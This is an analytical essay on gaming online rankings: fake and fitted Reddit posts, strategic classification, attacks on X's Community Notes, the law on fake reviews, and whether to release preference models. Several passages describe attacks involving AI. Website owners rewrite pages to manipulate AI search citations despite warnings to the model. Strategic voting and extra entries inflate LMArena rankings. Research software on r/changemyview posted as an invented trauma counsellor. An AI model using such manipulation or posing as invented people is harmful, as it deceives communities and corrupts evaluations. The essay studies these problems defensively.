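Something draws these accounts to buying threads, but the data can't show what. A devoted fan or an employee posting in their spare time would leave the same pattern as someone the brand had paid. Vijeh looked up the 49 accounts' full histories and found that they were about 4.5 years old and spread over 66 subreddits, just like a comparison group. This is some evidence that the accounts weren't made for promotion, but it doesn't rule out payment, because a company can also pay a long-standing member.

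He published his data and code for the buying threads but withheld the usernames, so nobody else can check the account histories. That was reasonable, because naming the accounts would have exposed 49 people to accusations that his evidence could not support. Reddit has more evidence, including votes, IP addresses and sign-up details, but even those records wouldn't show a payment made outside Reddit.

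### When the votes are real

No method that looks for fake votes, including CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, can flag a post that was tailored to a learned model of a community's preferences if all its votes come from real people. Reddit would be right not to revoke those votes.

A platform could run its own model of what a community rewards and look for posts that the model rates unusually highly. But good posts also get high ratings, so removing highly rated posts would punish members who know their community well.

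A post may conceal, for example, that a company paid for it or that its author invented the illness it describes. Clues to this kind of deception come from reading the account's history. An account may claim to be a nurse in one thread and a retired soldier in another, or recommend the same product whenever the subject comes up. Reddit now lets users hide their history from other people. The company can still see it, but the volunteer moderators who do much of this detection work can no longer always compare what an account says in different places.

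Group detection is still somewhat useful when one operator runs many accounts, because the accounts may share machines or sign-up patterns even if every post is different and every vote is real. *EVILCOHORT* addressed this situation. One person who posts occasionally from one account leaves no such trace. Detection then depends on an admission, a leaked document, a payment record, or a rule that requires authors to declare their interest and gives them a reason to obey it.

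## Ranking rules that are harder to game

Authors change their posts to suit a ranking rule, and platforms change the rule in response. Searching for fake accounts doesn't help when every vote is real, so a platform also needs a rule that gives authors little to gain from imitating good content.

### The basic model

Computer scientists study this contest under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat it as a game in which the platform moves first and announces a rule f that accepts or rejects content. An author with content x then changes it to whatever x′ maximises

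f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of the change. Their example is a school that admits pupils according to the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads.

Suppose a site promotes every post that rates at least 10 on some measure of quality. Promotion is worth 1 to an author, and raising a post's rating by one unit takes 2 in effort, measured on the same scale. An author whose post rates 9.6 gains 1 for 0.8 of effort, so the change is worthwhile. An author at 9.4 would need 1.2 of effort and leaves the post alone. Every author within half a unit below the cut-off changes their post. If a language model reduced the effort to 0.5 per unit, every author within two units would.

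The site could raise the cut-off to 10.5. Reaching it would be worth the effort for authors at 10 or above but not for authors below 10, so the site would promote exactly the posts it wanted. But deserving authors between 10 and 10.5 would have to spend effort on changes that don't make their posts better. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count this effort as a loss and propose a gradual rule. For example, the chance of promotion could rise steadily from 0 at 9.75 to 1 at 10.25. An extra 0.1 would then add 0.2 to the chance but take 0.2 in effort, so nobody would gain by adapting.

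The table compares the three rules for a site with 100 authors in each unit of the quality scale. Each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Effort wasted by deserving authors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Cut-off at 10.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance rising from 9.75 to 10.25 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Braverman and Garg point out that once authors stop adapting under the gradual rule, the site could make fewer mistakes by going back to a sharp cut-off, which would start the gaming again. They suggest blurring the measurement of quality instead, because a site can't use exact values it never sees.

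All of this assumes that the platform knows what adaptation costs. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, note that the cost also depends on the platform's earlier decisions. The model can still help when its cost estimates are only roughly right. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using estimates of what each change would cost a spammer. Removing a link to malware, for example, has a high cost because it defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong. A ranking rule should therefore rely on features that are hard to fake.

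### Improvement and imitation

Some adaptation is welcome. If a rule favours clear writing and authors respond by writing more clearly, readers benefit. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define a rule's effect on quality as

improvement = average quality after authors adapt − average quality before

A rule encourages improvement if this number is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many open-source contributions. The rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will pad their records without learning anything.

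Any method that reliably rewards improvement therefore has to work out which features cause quality, and the three researchers prove that this is as hard as discovering cause and effect in general. Past votes alone can't show which features cause quality. In Gao and colleagues' CHASE simulation, for instance, features of the top documents became weaker signs of quality as other writers copied them.

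Gaming and quality can also appear in the same post. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can invest in quality, which readers like, and in easy tricks, which raise engagement but annoy readers. Readers leave if the annoyance outweighs the quality, so creators who use more tricks also need more quality to keep them. The researchers also found a positive correlation between tricks and quality in a set of Twitter posts.

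In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators need less quality to make up for annoying readers. Ranking by engagement can also leave readers worse off than showing them acceptable posts at random. Both results come from a simplified market with one recommendation at a time, and the Twitter data test only the correlation.

### Hiding the rule or the score

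Secrecy looks like the obvious defence, but Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. Secrecy can even do harm. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

error when authors respond to their guess about the rule − error when they know the rule

In the example above, suppose the site keeps its cut-off of 10.5 secret and authors believe it is 10.3. Deserving authors between 10 and 10.3 improve their ratings to 10.3 and stop, and those between 10.3 and 10.5 change nothing. The site rejects all 50 of these authors. The rule would make no errors if authors knew the cut-off, but a guess that is off by 0.2 leads to 50 errors, because the site chose 10.5 on the assumption that deserving authors would reach it.

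Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the site uses the simple cut-off of 10 but authors believe it is 9.8, the undeserving ones stop short of 10 and the site makes no errors. Secrecy may therefore protect a rule that ignores gaming but undermine one designed to withstand it. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan applications, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. Newcomers to an online community are probably in a similar position.

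Muchnik and colleagues' experiment showed that a higher visible score by itself makes readers more likely to upvote. Hiding scores from readers would remove that effect, though not the advantage of a higher position on the page. Showing a slightly inexact score would also make it harder for manipulators to tell which of their fake votes had counted.

Hiding scores for the first few hours or adding a small random error to them does little against content tuned to a model of community preferences. These models learn from final scores, so a temporary delay leaves their training data intact. A small random error would hardly matter to a model like those in VASTU, which only has to separate highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones. To keep scores out of the training data, a site would have to hide them permanently, and its members would then lose a guide to what is worth reading.

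### Random readers and limits on authors

On a site that ranks posts by votes, a post's starting position matters a great deal and depends partly on luck, as Stoddard found on Hacker News. A site could reduce the role of luck by showing each new post to a random sample of readers and ranking it by their reactions.

Random sampling also weakens fake votes, because manipulators can't choose which posts their accounts will judge. If a manipulator controls 50 of a community's 10,000 active accounts and a post goes to 200 randomly chosen accounts, on average only one will be the manipulator's. With the same 50 accounts in a community of 500 active accounts, the average is 20, so small communities would remain exposed. Sampling doesn't help against posts that a model has fitted to readers' tastes, because random readers sincerely like them.

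The drawback of random sampling is that some readers see bad posts that a ranking would have hidden. The best evidence that it is practical comes from X's fact-checking system, described below, which now uses random sampling as a safeguard.

Ranking systems commonly limit repeated posts by the same author. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author in a reader's feed, and gives variety as the reason. Such a limit could also reduce the rewards of gaming, because fitted content gains little per post and the gains add up only over many posts. But X has published no measurement of this effect, and the limit applies to accounts, so someone could avoid it by spreading posts across 20 accounts if the platform can't link them to one person.

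### Signals other than engagement

A platform could also reward something harder to fake than a click. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, studied AI search systems that write answers and cite web pages. In their simulations, website owners rewrote pages to win more citations, and the search system adjusted its defences after each round. When the defence was a standard warning to the AI about manipulation, the pages accumulated unsupported claims over five rounds, and the answers became less useful than they would have been without manipulation.

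Their analysis shows why penalties tend to fail. A penalty targets surface patterns that manipulators use, but good pages often have the same patterns. The more strongly those patterns correlate with quality, the more good pages a strong penalty removes, so the best penalty gets weaker. Above a certain correlation, the best penalty is zero. Removing posts that a community preference model rates unusually highly has the same problem.

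Xu and colleagues therefore added a reward for each checkable fact that a rewrite makes more prominent, up to a maximum. Their system finds these facts by comparing the old and new versions of the page. On a page about earphones, for example, highlighting an eight-hour battery life earns credit if the original page supports the claim, while "expert-recommended" earns none and counts as a sign of manipulation. On a combined measure of defence and usefulness, the system beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points across three sets of queries.

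However, the system checks facts against the owner's original page, so a claim that was false from the start still earns credit. Many Reddit posts contain nothing that a platform could check, and a made-up story about an illness can be as internally consistent as a true one.

### Weighting votes and bridging

A site can give some accounts' votes more weight than others. If a new account's vote counted for a tenth of a normal vote, 50 new accounts would add only five votes to a post. But hijacked old accounts would keep their full weight, and real newcomers would have less say.

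Bridging-based ranking judges votes by who agrees with whom. It rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so a large group with one viewpoint can't win by numbers alone. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula at its core:

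predicted rating = constant + rater's leaning + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's leaning is a general tendency to rate notes generously or harshly. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale that the system learns from the ratings, usually corresponding to left and right in politics. The system chooses all the values together so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values. X shows a note to everyone only if its quality is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is not too extreme.

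Suppose that 90 raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 call a note helpful and 10 raters at −0.5 call it unhelpful. Leave out the penalty, treat all the raters as equally generous, and take the constant as 0.17, its approximate real value. The note's quality and viewpoint then have to satisfy

0.17 + quality + 0.5 × viewpoint = 1

0.17 + quality − 0.5 × viewpoint = 0

Solving the formula gives the note a quality of 0.33 and a viewpoint of 1. The note fails even though 90% of raters approved of it, because the formula attributes their approval to a shared viewpoint. If both groups had called it helpful, its quality would have been 0.83 and its viewpoint 0.

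The penalty keeps a note's score close to neutral when it has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. A note whose ratings imply a quality of 0.5 needs about 36 ratings to pass 0.40. This protects against a handful of early fake ratings, but it also delays good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it.

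A single scale also can't represent every kind of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one dimension "to avoid overfitting", meaning extra dimensions might capture noise. Selvam and colleagues add that a system with more dimensions might learn to bridge differences in tone or humour, which have little to do with accuracy.

### Faking agreement

Selvam and colleagues tested whether a coordinated group could make a note look as though opposing sides had approved it. In their simulation, the group's accounts first built rating histories that made them appear to hold different views, then all rated the target note helpful. The researchers used X's real data from January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings each recent note would need to reach the threshold.

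| Notes with quality | Share that fewer than 10 added ratings could push over the threshold |
|---|---|
| below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2–31.6% |

The ranges depend on how extreme the fake viewpoints can be. The headline figure of 10.7% assumes they can span the full range of real viewpoints, while the simulated accounts achieved a narrower range, which gives 7.0%. The attack works best on notes that were already close to publication, and hardly at all on clearly bad ones.

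The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality score. The system in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and uses the line's height at the neutral point as the score. If all the raters sit at −0.5 and like the note, one "not helpful" rating from −1 pulls down the left end of the line and tilts it upwards to the right, so its height at the neutral point rises.

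These tests covered only the core formula. X also discards ratings from accounts that keep rating together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side. After this study, X added a check that recalculates a note's quality using only ratings X requested from randomly chosen contributors, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the overall figure. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, which gave them access to the system and an interest in its reputation.

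Bridging does not stop text tailored to please both sides. To plan the fake ratings, Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict a note's quality and viewpoint from its wording alone, with moderate accuracy. Their model is close to a community preference model, and someone could use one like it to choose among drafts of a note. X's terms forbid outsiders from training such models on its notes, but the study shows that it can be done.

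### Burying helpful notes

Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data, so they knew how helpful each note really was. The data had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, and some raters deliberately marked down notes that deserved publication.

When these raters acted independently and consistently, the system published none of the helpful notes once they made up about 12% of all raters. When they targeted only one side's notes, they had to make up about 20%, but at that share they suppressed every helpful note from that side without affecting the other side's notes. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as little as 5% could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

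X uses a form of vote weighting that should have stopped this, dropping raters whose judgements match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were rare, but a large enough group of them changed the outcomes, which made them look reliable.

The percentages are less alarming at X's scale, because the system had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. But a group that concentrated on a few notes would need far fewer, since a typical published note has fewer than 60 ratings. The simulation also used a version of the code that predates the random-sample check, and assumed that people rate notes as the formula describes.

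Two 2026 proposals try to make such attacks harder. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, would weight each rater by how well their past ratings track the quality of notes, after allowing for viewpoint. The current formula gives everyone equal influence at that stage. It also treats new raters as politically neutral until there is evidence otherwise, which makes their approval especially valuable.

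They tested their version on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the current formula, and simulated attacks moved the scores of targeted notes much less. But the weights depend on agreement with the system's estimates of quality, so a group large enough to shift those estimates might get high weights, as the bad raters did in Truong and colleagues' simulations.

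Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong as that of at least five notes X has already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition from each side. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. It published the notes it shared with X a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. Randomly sampled raters called the additional notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for all of X's published notes.

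Adding this rule to X's system would make it harder to bury a note but easier to promote one. In simulated attacks, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system and 5.6% with the new rule. Five accounts could promote 4.0% of their targets under the current system and 17.7% with the new rule. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on whether missing or false corrections are the bigger concern for a platform.

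### Rankings of AI models

Votes also decide some of the best-known rankings of AI models. On LMArena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a strength s for each model, such that

chance that A beats B = e^(s of A) ÷ (e^(s of A) + e^(s of B))

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such rankings shift by adding up to 10,000 strategic votes to about 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models. These votes raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could rise by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Votes on other models also mattered, because a vote against a close rival lowers the rival's strength.

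The closest parallel to fitted content was a method that used only honest votes. A model's supporters can ask questions only in areas where it does well, then vote for whichever answer is better. By asking in Hungarian, they could move one model from 33rd place to 18th. Some models moved with as few as 500 such votes. A check for dishonest votes would not detect this method, just as it would not detect fitted content in a Reddit post that readers sincerely like.

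Companies can also raise a model's rank by entering extra models. Adding ten copies of a model that usually loses to the promoted model but beats its rivals raised the promoted model by up to 15 places, and combining this with selected questions raised one model by 45. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. To counter selected questions, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight.

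None of this was tested on the live site, and some of the voting attacks require guessing which models wrote the answers. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so gains that took 2,000 votes in the test would take about 100,000 there. Its code and search rankings are closer in size to the test data.

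### Should platforms publish their ranking code?

In 2023, Twitter published the weights in its engagement formula but withheld the code for training most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, for fear that people would use it to game the system, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In May 2026, its successor X released tools for detecting spam and enforcing its policies, along with a small trained version of its ranking model that anyone can run, but its notes leave out the engagement weights.

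The main argument for publication is that it lets outsiders examine the system. Truong and colleagues studied X's system because Meta and TikTok, which use the same core algorithm for their own notes, give researchers no access to their code or data. Selvam and colleagues' study also depended on X's openness, and X fixed the weakness they found before they published their study.

Some theoretical work also supports disclosing the rules. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that revealing what a platform rewards may raise the quality of what people read, because in their model, making tricks easier can lead creators to put more effort into quality. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a rule-maker who uses random choices can do better by announcing them. If creators know that everything will pass in a certain round, they have no reason to disguise their content,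 so the rule-maker sees it as it really is.

The argument against publishing the code is that attackers can read it too. X also publishes the ratings of notes after 48 hours, and Selvam and colleagues found that training a model to predict note scores from this data costs next to nothing. The small ranking model could similarly help anyone compare drafts of a post before publishing one. It is unclear how well that would work because, according to X's notes on the model, it looks up stored representations of posts and users, and an unpublished draft may not have a useful one.

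Published code also reveals only part of how a feed works. In the Knight Institute's analysis, Arvind Narayanan pointed out that what a feed shows depends mostly on data about users, models trained with that data and how users respond, which outsiders can't reconstruct from the code. He thought the risk of gaming was no argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and adjust their systems.

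Keeping ranking rules secret helps most against fake votes, because attackers benefit from knowing how much an early vote counts or what triggers a check. It helps much less against content fitted to what a community rewards. The VASTU models learned what 15 subreddits reward from public comments and scores, without access to Reddit's ranking code, so keeping that code secret would not have stopped them.

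Some defences also work when everyone knows about them. X released the code for its random-sample check, but an attacker who reads it still can't choose whose ratings X will request.

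## What the law forbids and what researchers should release

Platforms can discard fake votes and change their ranking rules, but they can't fine the people who buy the votes. Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can apply to many sellers who buy votes or post disguised adverts. It does not apply to someone who writes an honest post and uses a community preference model to choose the wording. Researchers therefore have to decide how freely to share such models.

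### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced a rule on consumer reviews and testimonials since 21 October 2024. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter to companies suspected of violations, includes the rule's text and lists penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The rule bans anyone from knowingly selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence". An indicator is any metric the public uses to judge someone's influence, such as followers, views, likes or comments. The list doesn't mention upvotes, but it only gives examples, and upvotes are similar to likes. An indicator is fake if it comes from a bot, a hijacked account or an account with no real person behind it. The definition also covers any other indicator that doesn't reflect a real person's activities or opinions, which might include upvotes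 from people paid to vote for posts they haven't read.

A buyer breaks the rule only if the votes misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A start-up that buys GitHub stars to impress investors would probably break it, but an activist who buys upvotes for a political post probably would not. Unidan, the popular Reddit scientist who voted for his own posts from extra accounts, probably would not have broken it either, since he apparently had nothing to sell and used his own accounts.

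The rule bans businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the customer exists, whether they used the product or what happened when they did. A company's managers must also disclose their connection when they recommend its products, unless it is already clear to readers. The rule doesn't require paid influencers to disclose payment, but according to FTC staff guidance, hiding it could violate the FTC Act, the older law against deceptive business practices. According to the same guidance, the rule covers false claims about someone's experience of a product but not false opinions, so a person paid to say they liked a supplement they had taken would not break the rule by lying about liking it.

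The guidance also covers a business that hires influencers to persuade their followers to follow its account. FTC staff say this doesn't count as buying fake indicators, because the new followers are real people who made their own choice. By the same reasoning, upvotes from real readers are genuine even if software picked the words they upvoted.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC acted against a now-defunct seller of fake followers, views and likes before the rule existed. It sent ten warning letters in December 2025 and has pursued at least two companies under the rule.

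The case closest to this subject involves TruHeight, a brand of supplements marketed as helping children grow taller. The FTC's *TruHeight Complaint* alleges that the company used about 176 automated Facebook and Instagram profiles that posed as real people, and that a contractor generated their comments with ChatGPT. The FTC charged this as general deception under the FTC Act. Its two charges under the new rule concerned reviews written by employees and discounts for five-star reviews. The complaint dates the bot campaign to 2023, before the rule took effect, which may explain why the FTC did not charge it under the rule.

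The FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2026 and later made it final. The order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two owners cannot afford the full amount, so the FTC will suspend the rest once they pay $750,000.

In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint alleges that the owner, employees and relatives wrote positive reviews and that the company bought more. Neither case relied on the ban on fake indicators, so neither tests whether the ban covers upvotes.

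### European and British law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms responsible for assessing the risk of manipulation. This duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's first list of these, in April 2023, included Facebook, TikTok and Twitter but not Reddit. Article 34, reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires these services to assess "systemic risks", including risks from their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under the article's second paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, the assessments must cover intentional manipulation, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service".

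Bought votes are plainly inauthentic use, and disguised adverts posted from fake accounts probably are too. A platform could also treat text fitted to a community's tastes as intentional manipulation, since the law's wording doesn't limit manipulation to fake accounts. But the platform's duty is to assess and reduce risks, and that duty doesn't bind the person who posts the text.

Outsiders may also struggle to judge how well platforms do this. A board of national regulators must publish an annual overview of the main risks and what platforms do about them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the first overview, argues that the overview "largely remains a descriptive compilation of outputs" and faults how it documents its sources.

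A separate EU directive does apply to buyers. It bans businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements, including fake likes, to promote their products.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake consumer reviews since April 2025. A review is fake if it claims to reflect someone's genuine experience but doesn't. The Act also bans reviews that hide a payment or other reward to the writer, so it deals with undisclosed payment more directly than the American rule. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps against fake ones, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. An upvote on a discussion isn't obviously a review, so bought votes would probably fall under the Act's general ban on misleading commercial practices.

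| Practice | US rule | EU's DSA | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought votes | banned if used commercially | platform must assess the risk | probably banned as misleading, if commercial |
| Undisclosed paid posts | banned if the customer or experience is invented; otherwise the FTC Act may apply | platform must assess the risk if the use is inauthentic | banned for reviews |
| Honest text chosen with a preference model | not covered | platform may include it in its assessment | not covered |

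### Why honest fitted text is legal

Consumer law mostly forbids deception about who is speaking, what they experienced, who paid them and whether the votes came from real people. A post tuned to a community's tastes can be honest about all of these. Suppose a hobbyist restores an old knife, writes ten true accounts of the repair and posts the one that a model trained on the forum's votes rates highest. She did the work, nobody paid her and real members upvote the post. If a knife company had invented her and the repair, the American rule would apply because they were fake, whether or not the company had used a model.

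Consumer law often does not apply even when the person posting is invented. For example, the trauma counsellor that the Zurich researchers' software made up on r/changemyview was not selling anything.

A law against fitting a model to what a community rewards would be hard to justify, because editors also choose between drafts by guessing what readers will like. It would be even harder to enforce, because a court could not tell from a finished post whether a person or a model had chosen the draft.

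In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. The case settled, but in December 2025 the FTC reopened it on its own initiative and cancelled the order, a step the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called exceptionally rare. If the maker of a review generator can avoid liability, researchers who publish a model that only scores text seem unlikely targets, though a future commission may disagree.

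### What communities could gain

Reddit gives its volunteer moderators a queue of reported and removed posts, but no similar queue for finding good ones. Many moderators spend more than 20 hours a week moderating, and in a large community they can't read everything.

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) presents the Positive Queue, a browser extension that uses a model to predict which contributions a community will like. It marks those contributions and lets moderators reward the author and explain what was good about the contribution. Five moderators tried it, four of whom had 6 to 14 years of experience. They combined the predictions with actual engagement and their own judgement, and used mismatches between prediction and engagement to find good contributions that people had overlooked, which vote counts alone can't reveal.

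Lambert and colleagues cite earlier research which found that positive feedback on Reddit leads people to post better content, post more often and break fewer rules. Their own study did not try to show whether the Positive Queue improves a community, and was too small to do so. The moderators also used some of its features for punishment, which is a reason for caution because a low predicted score could become an excuse to remove an unusual comment.

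A preference model could help newcomers too. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues found that communities' written rules mostly list what is forbidden. None covered the writing choices that the study linked to upvotes. The researchers cite an experiment on r/science in which a pinned comment stating the rules raised first-time commenters' compliance by about 8 percentage points and newcomers' participation by about 70%. That comment did not use a model, but its success suggests that many newcomers would follow good advice if they had it.

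Public preference models could give readers more control over their feeds. In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues imagine a catalogue of "curation lenses", small models that reorder a feed according to what a particular kind of community values. Someone might use a science lens for news and a supportive one for health advice. People might be able to run models this small on their own devices, and other researchers have already reordered feeds with browser extensions, without the platform's help. If only platforms had preference models, readers would depend on them to offer these lenses.

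The strongest argument for releasing the models openly is that platforms and well-funded marketers can train their own, while volunteer moderators and ordinary readers mostly can't.

### How the same score helps a manipulator

A preference model gives a comment the same score whether a moderator is looking for comments to reward or a marketer is deciding which of 50 drafts to post. Goyal and colleagues suggest using the scores to rank candidate replies, fine-tune text generators, and find successful examples for a generator to imitate. All of these uses would help a manipulator as much as an honest developer.

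VASTU's best models are modestly accurate, but that is enough for both moderators and marketers. A moderator can skip a dull comment that the model picked, and a marketer whose post fails can try another.

The data are also easy to obtain for busy subreddits. To find the 2,500 highly upvoted comments that VASTU took from each subreddit, someone would have to check the scores of about 50,000 comments. A subreddit as busy as r/changemyview, with about 7,000 comments a day, produces that many in about a week. One with 100 comments a day would take well over a year, and its members' tastes might change in the meantime. Small communities are therefore harder to model, although they are the easiest to manipulate with fake votes.

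Many people could do the technical work. Small models are enough, and Goyal and colleagues wrote part of their code with AI coding assistants. Their published code makes it even easier to build a similar model from recent data.

Good uses of these models are hard to separate from bad ones. If a writing aid for newcomers displays a predicted score as someone types, both newcomers and spammers can revise a post until the score goes up. General advice with examples, such as "describe what you have already tried", would give newcomers much of the benefit without giving spammers a score to optimise.

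### Who would carry out the safeguards

Goyal and colleagues warn about misuse and call for transparency about how rankings work, ongoing monitoring for unintended effects, and meaningful user control over what the algorithms show. These safeguards would have to come from whoever uses the model to rank content, either the platform or, for a tool like the Positive Queue, the community's moderators. They would not restrict someone who downloads the code to choose which drafts to post.

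Transparency would let readers know that a model's predictions affect what they see. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except very small ones, to describe in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. These descriptions help readers understand a feed, but manipulators can also use them to work out what to aim for. Researchers disagree about publishing ranking code because of the same trade-off.

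Monitoring is harder, because posts fitted to the model win real votes and no single post looks suspicious. Moderators could still check whether the model was becoming less useful by rating 100 of its top picks each month, mixed with 100 random comments, without knowing which were which. If they judged 60 of the picks good in January and 40 in December, with no change in the random comments, either tastes had changed or writers had learned to imitate what the model rewards. The test wouldn't show who was responsible, but it would show when to retrain or drop the model. It would also take up volunteer moderators' time, which the tool was partly built to save.

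User control offers some protection if readers choose different lenses, since a post fitted to one may do badly on another. But if 90% of readers keep the default, a manipulator only has to fit posts to that lens. Goyal and colleagues also warn that well-optimised feeds could create echo chambers. User control doesn't address this risk, because readers might choose those feeds.

### What to release

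Researchers can release a model in stages, restrict who can use it, or withhold the data without waiting for platforms to act. Each of these measures works less well when a capable attacker can train a similar model.

Staged release helps when the early stages reveal misuse or give others time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI released increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. Two graduate students released a replica of the largest version before OpenAI released the original. A preference model is far cheaper to reproduce. Researchers would also learn little about misuse from the early stages, because a post written to fit a community's tastes doesn't show which model, if any, helped write it.

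Limits on data access slow down researchers as well as manipulators. Reddit has already made bulk data harder to get, which affects academics who respect its terms more than spammers who ignore them. A platform could instead give access only to approved researchers, and the DSA lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. But it is hard to stop a manipulator who needs only one community's comments from collecting scores that any visitor can see.

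Access controls look more promising, especially if they limit what people can do with a model as well as who can use it. A research team could run the model as a service that scores only comments already posted in the relevant community. Moderators could use it to find overlooked contributions, and a browser extension could use it to reorder a feed. Someone choosing between 50 drafts would have to post them all first, which would defeat the purpose of choosing. The service couldn't help newcomers with unfinished posts, but written advice could.

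Such a service would stop people who want a ready-made tool and lack the skill or patience to build one, but not a determined attacker, who could collect recent votes and train a model. The case for restrictions depends on how many manipulators fall into each group, which is unknown. If most can build their own model, restrictions mainly hurt moderators and researchers, but if most can't, a public model that scores any draft could let many more of them produce fitted content.

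VASTU's release seems reasonable by this standard. Its comments date from 2016 and 2017, so a model trained on them would poorly predict what the same subreddits reward now, but other researchers can still use them to check the results and compare methods. There is a much stronger case for restricting a ready-to-use model trained on this year's votes in a named community. Before releasing one, researchers should consult that community's moderators, who would have to deal with the posts written with it.
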